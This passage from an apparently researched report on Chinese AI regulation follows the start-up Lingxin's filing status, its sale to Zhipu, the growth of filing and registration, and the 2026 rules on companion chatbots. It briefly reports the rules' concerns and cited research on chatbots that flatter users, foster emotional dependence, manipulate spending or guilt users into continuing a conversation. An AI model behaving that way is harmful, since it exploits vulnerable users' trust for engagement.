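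However, this would be a doubtful description of Lingxin's legal position. Zheshang's note lists the Zhipu service that passed as Zhipu Qingyan, a general chatbot, while TMTPost lists the underlying model, GLM. Approval of the chatbot would not obviously extend to another company's virtual boyfriends. The lighter registration procedure in the Guangzhou industry bureau's guide would not have suited a retrained model. MLex reports that 105 applications and features completed registration in 2024, but there is no sign that this route was open in August 2023. The iReader programme relied mainly on Alibaba Cloud's technology, yet it still appeared in the January batch as a separate approval.

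Of the four explanations, Zhipu's filing best explains why anyone would connect Lingxin with August 2023, because it is the only one that rests on a documented member of the batch. An algorithm filing is the next best explanation, and both could be true. A later filing by Lingxin itself is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. An unpublicised Lingxin filing in August is the least likely, since Lingxin would have had to take one of the last open places in a batch of 11 and keep quiet about it even while the company was being sold.

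## What filing meant for a company of Lingxin's size

Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its China App Store. Apple told developers it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government", according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023). Shen reported in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* that the apps disappeared on Tuesday 1 August. This is almost certainly the removal that Han Kun dates to 31 July without naming the store.

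The notice that Han Kun reproduces required licences, including one from the industry ministry, and referred developers to the deep synthesis rules. It did not mention the Interim Measures. No company had yet passed filing under the Measures, so the apps cannot have been removed for lacking it. But the removals showed how quickly a chat product could lose its main route to iPhone users.

The removals also affected large companies. According to 9to5Mac (2023), the apps removed included the one for iFlytek's Spark model, launched on 29 June, and ChatGAi Plus, then ninth on the store's chart of paid apps. iFlytek opened its model to the public with official approval five weeks after the removal, and had an established speech technology business in the meantime. A start-up with one consumer app would have had much less to fall back on. None of these reports mentions a Lingxin product.

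Article 21 of the Measures refers regulators first to existing laws on matters such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information, some of which carry fines. The Measures themselves provide only for warnings, orders to make corrections and suspension, not fines. But suspension could easily cost a company with one main product more than a fine would.

### What a filed company could do

A filed company could open its service to everyone, as Baidu, Baichuan and SenseTime did at once. It could also advertise its status, and a later guide from the Guangzhou industry bureau allows companies to display their filing number prominently on their website or app.

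Filing might have helped more with Lingxin's sales to other businesses, since these were further along than AiU. In August 2023, Han Kun expected algorithm filing and security assessment to become conditions for supplying customers in heavily regulated industries such as finance, telecoms and healthcare. Lingxin already worked with a mental health platform. Such a customer would have had good reason to ask whether the model was lawful before letting patients use it.

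### The sale to Zhipu

Lingxin released CharacterGLM and began testing Echo in August 2023, and by 22 September Zhipu had bought the whole company. If Lingxin did pass filing in the first batch, it stayed independent for only about three weeks afterwards. TechNode cited an unnamed industry insider who put Lingxin's valuation at "hundreds of millions of yuan" when the deal closed.

Zhipu later disclosed a much lower price. It already owned about 5 per cent of Lingxin, and in September 2023 it agreed to buy the remaining 94.98 per cent for 73,004,600 yuan in cash, valuing the whole company at about 77 million yuan. The insider may have been thinking of an earlier funding round, or may have been wrong.

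Despite the timing, the details of the deal suggest that filing neither raised Lingxin's value nor prompted the sale. The parties negotiated the price with reference to an independent valuation of Lingxin's net assets as of 31 May 2023, nearly six weeks before the CAC issued the Measures and three months before the first batch. The valuation therefore could not have included an August filing. The parties could have added a premium for one in September, but there is no evidence that they did.

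Zhipu also had little need to buy another company's filing, because it had passed in the first batch itself. It said it bought Lingxin to expand its share of the Chinese AI market. It was already Lingxin's investor and technical partner, and it raised about 410 million yuan in July and August 2023. These facts are enough to explain the sale even if regulation played no part.

Computing costs may have mattered more than filing. Zhipu spent 311.7 million yuan on computing services in 2023, more than four times what it paid for Lingxin. A small company that wanted to keep improving a 66-billion-parameter model would have needed a rich partner whether or not it had passed filing.

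It is also possible that Lingxin sold because it had *not* filed. Its chat product was stuck in testing, the rules had just come into force, and a company that had passed was already a shareholder. This explanation fits the dates at least as well as the idea that a successful filing attracted a buyer, but again there is no direct evidence for it.

There is better evidence that filing helped Zhipu's own valuation, which rose from about 7.2 billion yuan after its August 2024 funding round to 12 billion before the next one in November. Zhipu attributed the rise mainly to its chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, and noted that the product was among the first in China to complete filing. This explanation was meant for investors and does not separate the effect of filing from that of having a popular chatbot, but it shows that Zhipu thought early filing worth mentioning as a commercial asset.

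### What became of the model and the chat product

Zhipu finished paying for Lingxin in October 2024. Besides the original Beijing company, it now has a subsidiary called Shenzhen Lingxin Intelligent.

The products are harder to trace. Emohaa is still on sale. When Zhipu described its main models to investors in 2025, it focused on general language models, images and video, agents and coding, and left out CharacterGLM. There is no report of AiU or Echo opening to the public. Zhipu may have moved the character technology into its other products and dropped the consumer app, which would have competed for attention with Zhipu Qingyan.

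### The burden on a small company

Lingxin did not publish what filing cost or how many staff worked on it. The argument that filing favours large companies is therefore based mostly on the procedure itself.

Much of the filing work is the same whatever the company's size. Under the 2024 test, a start-up needs question banks and a keyword library as large as Baidu's. It also needs people for the legal, technical and data work, and may have to take them off product development. Lingxin was better placed than most start-ups because its founder's research group had already written thousands of safety prompts.

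The wait is probably the larger burden. The later guidance for Beijing allows about five months for preparation alone. If Lingxin had started when the CAC issued the Measures in July and needed that long, it would have been ready to submit in December, more than two months after its sale. A large company can pay its staff from other revenue while it waits, but a start-up has to use its investors' money and cannot find out in the meantime whether the public wants its product.

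On the other hand, filing arguably gives a small company credibility it would struggle to get any other way. Business customers who already know Baidu may know nothing about a two-year-old company selling virtual characters, but a number issued by the CAC shows them that officials have tested its service. The test is little evidence that the characters are any good, but it removes one reason not to buy.

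Both arguments can be right. Filing takes a larger share of a small company's resources, but a small company that gets through may also gain more from it. The gain depends heavily on timing. In August 2023, a filed start-up would have been one of 11 developers. By the end of 2025, it would have been competing with hundreds of other filed services, and filing had become an ordinary condition of doing business.

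### Registration and the growth of the lists

A start-up that builds on someone else's filed model can now use the lighter registration procedure (登记), which local regulators handle. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company does not have to submit a security assessment report, but it still has to provide a service agreement, a privacy policy, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. If its registration succeeds, it receives a launch number that it can display just as a filed company displays its filing number.

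MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the CAC's totals up to the end of 2025. These totals and the earlier official counts show how quickly filings and registrations have grown.

| Period | Services filed | Applications or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | None reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |

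The 48 filings of January and February 2026 would bring the total to 796 if no filings had dropped off the list. Registration roughly tripled in 2025, while new filings rose by 87 per cent.

These figures are strong evidence that filing is open to more than a few very large companies. They do not show how many of the companies are small, how many applicants gave up, or how long applicants waited. One company can also hold several entries. So the lists can grow quickly even if a first-time applicant with ten employees still finds the process very difficult.

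The choice between the two routes would affect how a company like Lingxin designed its product. If it wrote character profiles and sent them as prompts to a filed model, it could probably register. Fine-tuning a model, as with CharacterGLM, would require a full filing, so the extra training would have to improve the characters enough to justify the delay. It is not clear that it would, since GPT-4 roughly matched the largest CharacterGLM in the Tsinghua ratings without special character training.

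Registration also makes the start-up dependent on its supplier's prices and decisions. Zhipu runs a programme, Project Z, that gives early-stage companies access to its models and technical support. This lowers the cost of entry for small companies, but it also gives the owners of filed models a steady supply of customers. The two-track system helps start-ups that make applications more than those that want to train their own models.

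### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

In 2023, Lingxin's characters came under the same general rules as a writing assistant. They would now also come under the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the 2026 rules), which went out for consultation on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other authorities adopted the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

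According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Han Kun, 2026), the rules cover services that offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction with an AI that simulates a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside the rules if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. A companion chatbot is clearly covered. Lingxin described its model with the word 拟人, which also appears in the rules' Chinese title.

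A provider must carry out a security assessment and submit the report to its provincial cyberspace office in any of these situations:

- It launches a human-like interactive service or adds such a feature to an existing one.
- The technology changes significantly.
- The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

Launching the service triggers an assessment even for a small company. The user thresholds require another assessment when a product becomes popular.

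The content rules go beyond the political and illegal material that dominated the earlier tests. A service must not encourage or glamorise suicide or self-harm, verbally abuse users, or flatter them excessively. It also must not draw them into emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, which could include spending money.

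Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of a Chinese research centre on AI governance, described the concern behind these rules in an interview, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). A chatbot responds at any hour and almost never disagrees, so a lonely user may confide more and more in it and lose the correction that other people provide. She also cited foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation. Han Kun adds that a companion without a face or body can be as risky as a realistic avatar, because text leaves more to the user's imagination.

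The protections for minors are stricter. Providers must identify underage users and offer a minors' mode with time limits, blocked characters and risk warnings. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Providers must also audit how they handle minors' data, either themselves or through a professional firm, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

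### A product like Lingxin's under the new rules

The table applies these duties to what Lingxin was building in 2023.

| Feature in 2023 | Main consequence since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual boyfriends and other love characters | Adults only, with a way to identify minors |
| Characters that stay in role | Clear notice that the user is talking to an AI |
| Training on conversations with early users | Separate consent to use the conversations for training |
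| Replies that respond to the user's mood | Intervention when a user shows extreme emotion or faces serious danger |
| A character that guides children through questions | Possibly exempt as education, unless it develops a sustained emotional relationship |

The requirement in the first row would hurt a company commercially, because it would now have to keep virtual love, its strongest feature, away from everyone under 18. Virtual love was the only category where CharacterGLM clearly beat GPT-4.

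Consent is easier to fix, but fixing it would slow data collection. Han Kun notes that many companies had relied on users to opt out of training and may now have to change their systems. Lingxin could still train on conversations that early users had corrected, but only if those users agreed specifically to that use and not just to the app's general terms.

Intervention would require more engineering. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must offer comfort and encourage the person to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger or they risk major financial loss, the provider must do more, including contacting a guardian or emergency contact where necessary. CharacterGLM apparently had no separate emotion detector, and a model trained to stay in character might treat a real plea for help as part of the story. A provider would need to distinguish real distress from role-play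 without routinely reading private conversations. Xin considers how far providers should intervene an open question.

Dependence is more awkward because it is so close to what Lingxin was aiming for, which was memory, growth and engagement. None of these aims is illegal in itself, and Han Kun says the target is manipulation, not emotional expression. But a company would have to show that its characters do not keep users by flattering them or making them feel guilty for leaving. Short test conversations would do little to show this, since dependence develops over weeks or months.

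A company may also need an ethics review. Separate rules issued on 2 April 2026 require outside experts to review certain AI research, including human-machine systems that strongly affect people's emotions. Han Kun thinks human-like AI could well fall into this group. A company can skip the expert review if an existing filing or approval procedure already makes ethics a condition. Small companies without an ethics committee can use outside service centres.

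App stores must also check these services, so a company that ignored the 2026 rules could be removed from a store. It could also face action from the regulator, which can now impose fines.
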